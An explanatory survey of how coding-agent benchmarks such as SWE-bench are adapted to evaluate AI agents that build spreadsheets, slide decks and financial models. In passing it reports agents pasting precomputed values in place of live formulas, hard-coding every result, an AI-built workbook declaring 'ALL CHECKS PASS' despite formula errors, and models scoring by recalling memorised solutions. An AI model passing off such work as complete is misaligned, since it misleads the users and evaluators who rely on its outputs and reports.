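# Applying coding-agent evaluation methods to spreadsheets, slide decks and financial models

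## How coding agents are tested, and what office files are made of

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, opening files, running commands and reading the results. Coding agents write and repair software, and researchers usually evaluate them by running tests on the finished code and counting the tasks that pass. Agents now produce office files too. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer products that build whole spreadsheets in Microsoft Excel from a written request. Several research groups have tried to judge the quality of agents' spreadsheets, slide decks and financial models by borrowing the method used for coding agents.

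The method for testing coding agents took its present form when *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 real software repairs into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The best model tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. SWE-bench is no longer the standard for leading models (OpenAI stopped reporting scores even on its cleaned-up version in February 2026), but it is still the clearest example of how the method works.

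### The SWE-bench recipe

A repository is a folder containing a software project's files and the history of every change to them. On the hosting site GitHub, a user who finds a bug describes it in an "issue". A programmer who wants to fix it submits a set of proposed changes, called a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge if they are satisfied. Many pull requests also contain new tests, which are short programs that call the code with known inputs and report an error if the result is wrong.

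Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each candidate, they installed the project as it was before the fix, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the human programmer's fix and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate in the benchmark only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

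This procedure sorts the tests into two lists. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They are regression checks, which catch an agent that repairs one thing and breaks another. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The agent receives the issue text as its instruction, along with the repository as it was just before the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent does not see the hidden tests. It works in a container, a sealed-off environment that holds the project and the software it depends on. The 2023 benchmark used a lighter arrangement for its grading, and OpenAI and the benchmark's creators moved it to containers a year later. The research group Epoch AI runs the tasks itself. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, it cuts off network access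 and deletes the project history from after the issue, because that history contains the human solution.

When the agent has finished, the grading software restores the original repository, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's changes and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks one older feature scores zero, the same as an agent that changed nothing. The benchmark score is the pass rate, the share of tasks solved.

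### One bug, from report to verdict

Django, a Python framework for building websites, used to check new usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The pattern was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few other characters, with `^` marking the start of the name and `$` the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text. Django therefore accepted usernames that ended with a line break, as Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Grosse suggested using the stricter markers `\A` and `\Z` instead.

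OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the human fix, which changes two lines in one file. It replaces `$` with `\Z` in the checks for plain ASCII names and for names in other alphabets. A later copy of Django's test file, Debian's *test_validators.py*, lists names that each check must reject, including one that ends in a line break. The test fails on the old code, which accepts that name, and passes on the repaired code. The same file also tests password rules, for instance that a seven-character password fails when the minimum is eight. The username fix shouldn't change those results, so they are good regression checks.

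*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes how two agents handled this task. Both found the right file and edited the right two lines. One agent wrote three small test scripts, two of which crashed because Django's settings were missing, and never ran the project's own tests. The other ran all 494 tests in Django's authentication suite, and they passed. The SWE-bench verdict doesn't reflect this difference in testing because it depends only on the final code.

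Both agents also changed `^` to `\A`, exactly as Grosse had suggested. The human programmer had left `^` alone after confirming that the two markers behave identically in this setting. A grader that compared the agents' text with the human fix would have found a mismatch in both cases, while a grader that runs the code finds none. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that similarity to one reference solution is a poor measure of correctness, because a great many different programs do the same job. In their experiments, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on a standard text-similarity measure.

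### Harnesses and repeated attempts

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools and files, carries out its commands and gives it another turn; some papers call this a scaffold. A test of an agent is always a test of model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The effect can be large. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one, according to OpenAI. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out tasks and grades them. Here the word means the agent's own equipment.)

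The same agent can also succeed at a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because models choose their words partly at random. Researchers therefore run each task several times and report one of two figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced for customer-service agents, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are:

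- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, and the benchmark score averages the result over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of ten attempts at a task, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts, of which 10 contain only failures and 10 contain only successes. Pass@3 is then about 92% and pass^3 about 8%.

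Published results show the same spread. Chen and colleagues found that their model solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail service tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% in all of eight attempts. Pass@k makes sense when a quick check, such as a test suite, can pick out the good attempt. An analyst who receives three versions of a workbook has no such check and must review all three by hand, so pass^k is probably the less misleading measure for office work.

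### Cells, formulas and typed-in numbers

A workbook is a spreadsheet file. It contains one or more sheets, each a grid of cells with addresses such as B3. A cell can hold a value that someone typed or a formula, which computes the cell's value from other cells. If B1 contains this year's revenue, 100, and B2 contains a growth rate of 5%, the formula `=B1*(1+B2)` in B3 gives next year's revenue, 105.

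Recalculation means that the spreadsheet program computes every formula again so that the stored values match the current inputs. For example, if a user changes the growth rate to 3%, cell B3 should become 103. The file stores both the formula and its last result, so the stored result can be out of date if a program edits the file without recalculating it.

Someone could also have typed 105 straight into B3. A number typed where a formula should be is called a hard-coded value. The two versions look identical on the screen until the growth rate changes and the typed 105 does not update.

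Real workbooks chain thousands of such cells together, and people often make errors in them. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheet tasks, cites an audit of 50 working spreadsheets that found 117 errors, with effects of up to $100 million.

Many of the hardest spreadsheet tasks are financial models, workbooks that describe a company's past and project its future under stated assumptions. They are usually built around a three-statement model. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of this kind, describes the profit and loss statement as covering what the company makes and spends, the balance sheet as what it owns and owes, and the cash flow statement as how cash moves in and out. Formulas link the three statements. Each year's profit feeds into the owners' share on the balance sheet and is also the usual starting point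 of the cash flow statement, whose closing cash figure goes back to the balance sheet. What the company owns must then equal what it owes plus the owners' share. If it doesn't, the model contains a mistake, though a model that balances can still be wrong.

A discounted cash flow valuation, or DCF, estimates what a company is worth today from the cash it should generate in future. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the model divides each cash flow due in t years by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 9%, $109 due next year is worth $100 now. The analyst forecasts perhaps five or six years of cash flows in detail, estimates a "terminal value" for everything after that, and adds up the discounted amounts, including the discounted terminal value.

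The terminal value leaves a lot of room for judgement. Kundurthy and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a DCF workbook for the video game company Take-Two Interactive, which correctly calculates three share prices from one set of forecasts. Valuing the final year's earnings as the market values similar companies gives $380.88 a share. Using the prices paid in past takeovers gives $311.55, and assuming that cash flows grow by 2.5% a year for ever gives $218.75.

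### Slides as data and as pictures

A PowerPoint deck is also structured data. The file is a compressed bundle of text files that list the objects on each slide and each object's position, size, font and content. A program can easily read this list and confirm that slide 4 has a title, a chart and three bullet points.

The audience sees the rendered slides, though. Whether a sentence fits inside its box depends on the font and the program that draws the slide, and a chart can cover half a paragraph without breaking any rule of the file format. So a deck can pass every check on its data and still be unusable in a meeting. Spreadsheets have some of this problem too, because column widths, colours and number formats affect whether a colleague can follow the work.

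### What the coding method needs from the work

SWE-bench was possible because programmers write tests as part of their job and many of them publish their work. SWE-bench only had to filter and check those tests. Analysts rarely attach tests to a workbook, and firms keep their workbooks private because the files contain corporate secrets or client information, as Kundurthy and colleagues note. Benchmarks for office work therefore mostly need new grading criteria. Kundurthy and colleagues' benchmark has 131 tasks and 3,225 criteria, and it took hundreds of hours of experts' time.

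A workbook with live formulas better meets the need for a product that runs, because it is a kind of program. A grader can change an input, recalculate and check the outputs, much as a software test calls a function. This method tests only the values that formulas calculate. A sheet full of hard-coded values has nothing to run, and neither does a slide deck.

Software tests also need a reliable way to find the code they check. The Django tests call the two username checks by name, and those names existed before the agent started work. Jimenez and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests called a function created by the human fix, since no agent could be expected to guess its name. Edits to an existing workbook can meet this condition, because the benchmark can specify target cells, which must change for the task to count as done. A workbook built from scratch is harder to check. The request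 for the Take-Two model names four tabs, and one criterion requires the share price to be within 2% of $380.88, but a grader first has to find the cell where the agent put it.

Finally, the recipe depends on being able to judge whether something works separately from whether it is well made. This separation is imperfect even in software. Jimenez and colleagues warned that code that passes its tests may still be less readable or efficient than a person's. The evaluation group METR later asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review agents' patches that the automatic grader had marked correct, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). Still, a test can show whether the username check rejects the line break, which is worth knowing however well the code is written.

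In a financial model, being easy to read and change is part of the function, because managers take an analyst's workbook and try their own assumptions in it, often in a hurry. Yen and colleagues compare two ways of computing a company's total expenses, one in a single enormous formula and one in labelled steps. They consider only the version in steps acceptable in professional work, although both give the same number. They also describe an agent that completed a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows by calculating the answers elsewhere and pasting them in. Every number was right, so a check of the values would have passed the workbook, even though its results would not update when an assumption changed. For slide decks there is even less to test apart from appearance, mainly whether the file opens and whether the facts and figures are correct.

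## Where tasks come from and when they have one right answer

Many merged pull requests on GitHub come with an issue, an accepted fix and tests, so Jimenez and colleagues could build SWE-bench with very little manual effort. They noted that the benchmark could keep growing with bugs reported after a model's training ended, whose fixes the model can't have seen. To train models, they dropped the requirement for tests and collected another 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 more projects.

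Office work also produces a request, a finished product and a test, but they aren't kept together. The request is in an email or was made in conversation, the finished workbook is on a company drive, and the only test was a manager reading it through. Outsiders can't see any of these, so people who build benchmarks for office work have had to find substitutes, most of which take a lot of expert time.

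### Questions from Excel forums

The closest spreadsheet equivalent of a GitHub issue is a post on an Excel help forum. The user describes the problem and attaches a workbook, and somebody replies with a formula or a short program. For *SpreadsheetBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned threads from four such forums into 912 tasks.

They looked for popular, solved threads. Where a thread had no "solved" tag, GPT-4 judged from the replies whether it had been solved, since a thank-you note at the end usually means the answer worked. They threw out threads with no workbook, threads with too many replies, and questions about features such as buttons and input boxes. GPT-4 then condensed each remaining thread into a single instruction for annotators to check.

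The annotators applied the forum's solution to the workbook to get the reference answer. They added the answer's location, such as cells D2 to D6, to the instruction so that an automatic grader could check it. For nearly every task, they also made two altered versions of the data to cover awkward cases, such as an empty cell that should contain a zero, so most tasks have three versions of the file.

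These requests come from real users, but they are small. Four fifths of the spreadsheets have fewer than 50 rows, and the instructions average 86 words. People who are stuck on a formula post the formula without the budget or sales report it belongs to.

### Enron's emails and file versions

Occasionally, a whole office's files become public. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in 2001, and investigators later released its staff's emails. Researchers now have about 500,000 emails and 15,000 spreadsheets from 150 Enron executives and employees. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these files as the main source for *Finch*, a benchmark of finance and accounting work.

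Dong and colleagues originally hoped to find complete email exchanges, in which one person sends a file and asks for a change and another sends the corrected file back. Such a thread would be the office version of a pull request. They had GPT-5 search for emails that stated a business goal and mentioned an attached spreadsheet, but complete exchanges were rare. More often the thread had a clear goal and only one of the files, such as the updated schedule, and the experts had to find or create the missing one.

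They also derived tasks from successive saved versions of the same workbook. GPT-5 compared each version with the next and described the changes as a task. An expert decided whether the changes amounted to meaningful work, rewrote the task instruction, and edited both files so that they differed only in the ways the instruction described. For other tasks, experts wrote instructions based on finished reports and models from investment firms, governments and the World Bank.

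Five annotators spent more than 700 hours producing Finch's 172 workflows. A workflow is a request that may involve several steps. About 40% of the workflows needed at least one round of revision. Dong and colleagues report a total of 1,710 spreadsheets, but they count individual sheets and include repeats. There are 956 different sheets, in 301 Excel files.

The files are messy in ways that a task writer would be unlikely to invent. In one workflow the agent must check a headcount summary against the staff lists of 39 departments, whose layouts vary slightly, and then correct the totals, delete departments that no longer exist and add the missing ones. In another workbook, a pricing column's heading suggests a daily exposure figure, but its formula is for payments due after 55 days.

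Many of the requests have several acceptable outcomes, so human graders marked each result as a pass or a fail. GPT-5.1 Pro, one of the strongest products available in late 2025, passed 66 of the 172 workflows, or 38.4%. It passed 49% of the workflows with a single task, but only one of the 18 with four or more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25% overall. Newer models would presumably do better. To score them without repeating the human grading, Dong and colleagues built a language model judge, whose marks matched the human graders' on 82% of GPT-5.1 Pro's workflows.

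### Finished workbooks and invented tasks

Task writers can also start from the answer. For *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), financial experts built complete workbooks from company filings and other business data, then deleted parts or planted errors for the agent to repair. The intact workbook is the reference. The exact location of each planted error is known, but the mistakes experts consider plausible may differ from the ones people really make.

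Researchers can pay for access to some work that is otherwise kept private. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, licensed 1,001 valuation workbooks from a commercial data provider. Practising analysts had built them for paid work. For each of 196 companies, the agent receives three years of financial history and must build the rest of the model. About 600 of the workbooks are reserved for future tasks.

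The last option is to ask professionals to write new tasks based on their own jobs, as OpenAI did for its GDPval benchmark. The requests and solutions are then not already online, and the benchmark can cover any occupation whose members will take part. OpenAI describes the approach as resource-intensive.

| Source of tasks | Example | Expert time | Taken from real work | Already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
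| Merged pull requests | Jimenez and colleagues | Very little | Request, solution and tests | Everything |
| Forum threads | Ma and colleagues | A team of 20 annotators | Request, file and solution, all edited | The original thread |
| Emails and file versions | Dong and colleagues | About 4 hours per workflow | Files, and sometimes the request | The original files |
| Finished workbooks with parts removed | *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Nearly 5 hours per task | Company data | The data, but not the workbook |
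| Licensed workbooks | Lu and colleagues | 3 to 30 hours per original workbook | The finished workbook | Company results |
| Newly written tasks | GDPval | High | The expert's experience | Nothing at first |

The last column matters because language models are trained on web text. If that text includes a benchmark's tasks and solutions, a problem called contamination, a model can score well by repeating memorized answers. Ma and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewording the forum questions, changing the data and moving the tables to different cells. A model then can't copy the old answer, but it may still have memorized which formula solved the problem.

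Models may have trained on Finch's files, even though the files look private. Researchers have shared the Enron collection for two decades, and Dong and colleagues state that all their sources are public. When a task comes from two versions of a workbook, the later version is close to the answer and is in the same collection. The experts' new instructions and edits give some protection. Newly written tasks also stop being secret once someone publishes them. OpenAI recommends password-protecting benchmark files and including a distinctive marker text so that developers can filter them out of training data.

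### Which occupations get tested

If programming tasks are much easier to collect, benchmarks should contain many of them. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) checked this in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks and had GPT-5 match each sampled task to the jobs and activities in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

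Computing and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks, although it accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the matched examples, even though the study classes 88% of managers' work as digital. Legal work makes up 0.3%, though 70% of it is classed as digital. Larger benchmarks aren't necessarily broader. SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks touch 13% of the fields of work in the catalogue, while GDPval's 220 tasks touch 48%.

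Wang and colleagues argue that researchers prefer fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify. They infer this from the pattern and didn't ask any benchmark builders about their choices, but the costs in the table above also suggest it. The exact shares depend on which 43 benchmarks they picked. They also acknowledge that better programming helps with other work. For example, an agent often edits a workbook by writing code.

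### Correct work that fails the test

A realistic task can still be unfair if the request can reasonably mean two things. An automatic grader's tests or reference workbook are prepared before the agent starts and may fit only one meaning, so an agent that follows the other may fail.

OpenAI described a clear case from SWE-bench in 2024. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that an option called `copy` had no effect. One could fix this by making the option work, but the maintainers decided to retire it, and their test checks for a warning with one exact wording. They settled on that wording in a discussion that the agent never sees, so the agent would need to guess both the decision to retire the option and the text of the warning.

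Both SWE-bench and SpreadsheetBench have since gone through a large clean-up to remove such tasks.

### SWE-bench Verified

For the 2024 clean-up, OpenAI hired 93 experienced Python developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three rated it 2 or higher on either measure.

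This strict rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and many tasks had both problems. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this set, up from 16% on the original benchmark.

Part of that rise could be because the new set was easier. Reviewers thought that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, while fewer than 10% of the new set would take longer than an hour. OpenAI therefore compared tasks of similar difficulty and found that scores had risen within each group, as expected if the clean-up had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones. Still, the remaining tasks are small. In a sample from three of the projects, METR found that the human fix changed about 17 lines on average, compared with 33 in the original benchmark.

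The clean-up missed a lot. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on one way of writing the fix. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name crashes the test.
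- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked things the issue didn't mention. One human fix had solved three separate bugs in a mathematics library. The agent hears about only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 that nobody re-examined. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%.

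OpenAI also found that models had seen the tasks before. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns, trying to elicit details found only in the task or its solution. All three reproduced the human fix or exact wording from the issue for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, reproduced the username fix from Django, including the change from `$` to `\Z` and the line numbers.

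In 2023, it was hard to detect whether models remembered solutions. Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on bugs fixed before 2023 with scores on bugs fixed since, and found little difference for most models. OpenAI's examples prove that later models remember some solutions, but its post doesn't estimate how many points this adds to their scores.

Unfair tests make contamination worse, because passing them requires information that a model can reliably get only from memory. In one Django task, the tests require a setting named `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly required in the issue. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the detail that Django added this setting around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

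Scores have kept rising, and by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, according to the testing company Vals AI. It failed about 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed. Perhaps newer models are good at predicting what a project's maintainers would do, or the reviewers were too pessimistic about some of the tests. Memorization is also an obvious explanation, and the score can't distinguish between the three. For this reason, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

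### SpreadsheetBench Verified

The forum questions had a similar problem. Ma and colleagues gave 50 of their tasks to four Excel experts, whose solutions matched the reference on every version of the file in only 62% of cases. Some of the misses were no doubt ordinary mistakes, but others may have been good answers to unclear questions.

Shortcut, a company that sells a spreadsheet agent, worked with SpreadsheetBench's original authors to clean up the benchmark. *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025) lists four kinds of problem in the original tasks. Some instructions left out a necessary detail, such as a date format, and others had several valid interpretations. Some tasks used functions such as `RAND()` and `TODAY()`, whose results can change whenever the workbook recalculates. Others required colours, borders or fonts, which the grading program couldn't check.

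Shortcut first ran its own agent on every task several times. If the agent kept giving the same answer and the grader kept rejecting it, Shortcut prioritized the task for human review. Outside spreadsheet specialists then reviewed all the tasks and proposed corrections or removals. Shortcut had tested dozens of candidates for this job and hired about one in five. Its own data team checked the specialists' proposals, and the benchmark's authors reviewed the result.

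The reviewers removed 216 of the 912 tasks, leaving 696, and modified 382. Most of the changes were to the instructions, but 93 involved the reference workbook, which suggests that some of the original answers were wrong or incomplete. A later filter removed another 296 tasks because they were too easy for a simple agent, not because they were ambiguous. The final set has 400 tasks.

OpenAI's developers found problems in 68% of the tasks they reviewed, and 66% of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench had problems too. OpenAI had far more tasks than it needed, so it discarded the bad ones. Shortcut rewrote most of the bad SpreadsheetBench tasks. This kept more of the variety, but more than half of the 696 remaining tasks no longer exactly match what a forum user asked.

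Shortcut also has an interest in how these tasks turn out, because it sells an agent. It used that agent to decide which tasks people looked at first, so disagreements between the agent and the reference got the most attention. People reviewed every task and the authors did a final check, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

As evidence that the clean-up worked, Shortcut reports that its agent solved 98.2% of the 400 tasks in at least one of four attempts, against 86% on an average attempt. This shows that nearly all the reference answers are reachable, but not that they are the only good ones. If an instruction has two fair readings and an agent picks one at random on each attempt, it will match the reference at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time.

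Some ambiguity remained. GPT for Work, which sells a competing product, scored 370 out of 400 and reviewed its 30 misses. In *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*, it admits to 11 real errors and calls the other 19 debatable. One instruction requires a percentage as a whole number, with "67% WIN RATE" as the example, but also requires two decimal places in the same sentence. Another is to delete blank rows, but it doesn't specify whether a row is blank when only its first cell is empty.

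GPT for Work has an incentive to call its misses debatable, and the benchmark's team accepted four of the 21 corrections it proposed. But a review of one agent's failures can't find the unclear tasks that the agent happened to guess right. Even a few doubtful tasks matter near the top of the ranking, where GPT for Work was seven tasks behind the leader.

### Whether to remove the ambiguity

Vague requests are normal in office work. A good analyst asked to delete blank rows would ask which rows count as blank, or pick one reading and say so. GPT for Work's agent took the second approach, deleting only the completely empty rows and describing the alternative in its reply. A manager would probably have been satisfied, but the grader compares cells and gave the agent no credit.

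The clean-up also removes whole kinds of work, such as listing overdue invoices, which depends on today's date, and preparing a board report, which needs decent formatting. Shortcut acknowledges that the benchmark checks only whether cell values are correct, and that professionals also need workbooks they can maintain, audit and present.

The best reason to remove ambiguity from tasks is that these benchmarks can't test how well an agent handles vague requests. Nobody answers the agent's questions, and it gets no credit for a sensible assumption. An agent given an unclear task can only guess what the reference contains or remember it, so its score depends more on luck and training data than on its skill with vague requests. Clear tasks at least properly measure whether the agent can carry out a request it has understood.

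That defence works for details like blank rows and decimal places, which one more sentence in the instruction can settle, but not for professional judgements. Lu and colleagues' collection included several companies that two or three analysts had valued independently, so they graded the analysts against each other. They treated one analyst's workbook as the answer key and counted how many of the main figures in another analyst's workbook were close enough, for instance within 5% for forecast revenue and 10% for the share price.

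In 108 such comparisons, the median score was 0.33. The risk-free interest rate, which anyone can look up, was within the tolerance in 66% of the comparisons, but the discount rate, which depends on the analyst's view of the company's risk, was within it in only 13%. The median was the same when both workbooks used data from the same financial year, so different dates don't explain the disagreement. In all 14 same-year comparisons that included a share price, the two prices differed by more than 10%.

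Rewording the task can't make these analysts agree on a discount rate. A task writer can specify the rate, which gives the valuation one right answer, but then the task no longer tests whether the agent can choose a sensible rate. To test that choice, the grader has to accept more than one answer. For some figures, Lu and colleagues compare the agent's number with the range that professional analysts use.

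## Running and recalculating the files

A container for testing spreadsheet agents needs a program that can compute a workbook's formulas. Benchmarks usually install LibreOffice, a free office suite that can open and save Excel files. They don't use Microsoft Excel, where colleagues will open the file, because it doesn't run on Linux, which most of these containers use. *SpreadsheetBench 2*, for example, runs each task in a Linux container with Python, LibreOffice and no network connection.

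To check its own formulas, the agent needs a program that can recalculate the workbook, and the grader may need the same program to get the values it marks. Where LibreOffice and Excel behave differently, a workbook can work in LibreOffice in the container and fail in Excel on a colleague's computer.

### From a Python script to a stored value

In the three-cell workbook from earlier, a formula in B3 computes next year's revenue. An agent would usually build this workbook with a short Python script that uses openpyxl, a library for reading and writing Excel files. openpyxl can write formulas but can't compute them, so the saved file has a formula in B3 but no stored result. Any program that tries to read that result gets a blank.

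Next, the agent runs LibreOffice from the command line. LibreOffice opens the file, calculates B3 as 105, and saves a copy that contains both the formula and the result. The agent reads the copy to check its work, then submits that copy. A grading script can then read 105 from B3 and compare it with the expected value.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 investment banking tasks, includes these steps in the instructions every agent receives. The instructions include the exact LibreOffice command and a warning that a formula that hasn't been recalculated will read as blank or as an old value, often zero. An agent that skips recalculation can lose marks for a correct formula, unless the grader recalculates the file itself. According to *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026), the original SpreadsheetBench's grading software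 does this by opening each result in Excel before comparing any cells.

Some agents avoid the problem by doing the arithmetic in Python and writing only the answers into the workbook. Lau and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to model one software company, Datadog, buying another, PagerDuty, with cash, shares or a mix of both. The agent's script defined a function for writing Excel formulas but never used it, and every result was hard-coded. The workbook scored 22 out of 100.

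### Files that break when Excel opens them

Sigurðarson's employer, GRID, sells a spreadsheet engine, software that computes formulas without the rest of a spreadsheet program. GRID's *How AI builds a spreadsheet* (2026) describes several ways that using openpyxl with LibreOffice produces faulty files.

One cause is that Excel doesn't store every formula the way a person types it. Inside the file, newer functions need a prefix, so `XLOOKUP`, which finds a value in a table, must appear as `_xlfn.XLOOKUP`. If a script leaves out the prefix, the cell shows `#NAME?`, the error for an unrecognized name. A similar omission in the function `LET` is worse, because Excel then reports a problem with the file's content and offers to repair it.

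LibreOffice can also damage a workbook when saving it. Valuation models often contain a sensitivity table, a grid that shows the share price under different discount and growth rates. Excel can fill this grid by recalculating the model for each combination. When LibreOffice saves such a table, it writes a formula that Excel doesn't support. Excel then prompts the user to repair the file and turns every cell of the table into a fixed number. The numbers are correct for the current inputs, but they no longer change if someone edits the model.

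Other mistakes get through because LibreOffice is more tolerant than Excel. Suppose an agent creates a formal Excel table with the years 2025 and 2026 as column headings. openpyxl stores the headings as numbers, but Excel requires text. LibreOffice opens and recalculates the file without an error, so the agent's check passes, and the user is the first to see Excel's repair message. A grader that relies on openpyxl and LibreOffice could miss the mistake too.

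Anthropic has changed the instructions and scripts it gives its own agents for spreadsheet work. They now recalculate a copy of the workbook and write only the resulting values back to the original, so LibreOffice never saves the file the user receives. The same instructions tell agents not to use `XLOOKUP`, `FILTER` and several other functions, on the grounds that LibreOffice can't compute them. GRID points out that LibreOffice has supported these functions since 2024.

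An agent could lose marks for following that rule. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, which succeeds the benchmark by Yen and colleagues and has 101 tasks that involve building a financial model from its inputs. Every agent receives house standards like those of a real firm, in which `XLOOKUP` is preferred to the older `VLOOKUP`. An agent given both sets of instructions would have to break one of them.

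Poeltl and colleagues also attributed 15% of agents' wrong final answers to delivery and technical problems, including blank answer cells and formulas that showed `#NAME?` after recalculation. Working inside Excel doesn't always prevent these problems. In one workbook made with Anthropic's Excel add-in, the summary page read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculations contained `#NAME?` errors.

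### How often LibreOffice and Excel agree

In November 2026 GRID published a test of 13 spreadsheet engines, including its own. GRID took about 102,500 test cases from eight open-source collections, computed each one in Excel, and counted how often each engine gave exactly the same result. LibreOffice matched Excel on 87.4% of the cases, and GRID's engine matched it on 99.9%.

GRID stands to benefit from this result, although it has published the cases and the testing software so that others can repeat the comparison. The bigger limitation is that most of the cases test unusual situations, such as odd inputs to a function, while most formulas in a real financial model are sums and other simple arithmetic. So the result doesn't mean that LibreOffice gets one formula in eight wrong in an ordinary workbook.

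Some of the mismatches are also deliberate. One of the eight collections is LibreOffice's own, and LibreOffice matches Excel on only about 84% of it, because the expected answer in many of those tests differs from Excel's. For instance, LibreOffice calculates some interest rates for which Excel returns an error. This may be better mathematically, but it is still a problem for a benchmark if the user will open the file in Excel.

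GRID's test doesn't measure how many verdicts would change if the grader used Excel instead of LibreOffice, which is what a benchmark builder would most like to know. The number is probably small for ordinary formulas. The file damage described above seems a more serious risk, since a sensitivity table is a standard part of a valuation and one bad save can ruin it.

The engine also affects how well the agent works. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error and tries again. A spreadsheet agent can do the same only if something computes its formulas. Sigurðarson describes a task about savings that grow over 39 years, where each row depends on the one above. GRID's agent tried the formula in the live workbook, filled it down the column and read the results. An agent without an engine would have to reproduce all 39 steps in Python or write the formulas without seeing their results.

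A poor calculation engine may be worse than none, according to *Teaching Coding Agents to do Spreadsheets* (Campos, 2026), a talk about the work of the spreadsheet-tool company Witan Labs. If the engine supports only half of Excel's functions, the agent may write a correct formula, get an error and change the formula to something worse. Campos adds that faults in the tools often look like poor reasoning. For example, an agent that keeps repeating a failed command may be trying to work around a bug.

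GRID's agent, using Claude Sonnet 5, scored 91.25% on the 400 tasks of SpreadsheetBench Verified, slightly below what GPT for Work's agent had scored earlier. This shows that an agent with an engine can do well, but Sigurðarson doesn't report a run of the same agent without the engine.

### A bank's data inside a sandbox

Computing formulas is enough for tasks where the workbook already contains all the data. An investment banker also has to find data, so Lau and colleagues had to recreate more of the workplace.

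They used Harbor, an open-source framework that runs each attempt in its own isolated environment and lets researchers change the model or the harness with a single setting. The agent starts in a folder that may contain workbooks, reports and slides. These stand in for the data room, the collection of documents that bankers consult during a deal. Three further tools provide:

- share prices, analysts' estimates and accounts for about 690 US public companies
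- official company filings from the US Securities and Exchange Commission
- company logos for use in presentations

Each task is set on a fixed past date, and the files and tools contain only what people knew by then. The instructions forbid searching the web. These limits keep the agent from looking up the answer, just as Epoch AI deletes a software project's later history for SWE-bench. They also keep the answer constant, because a valuation based on live share prices would change every day.

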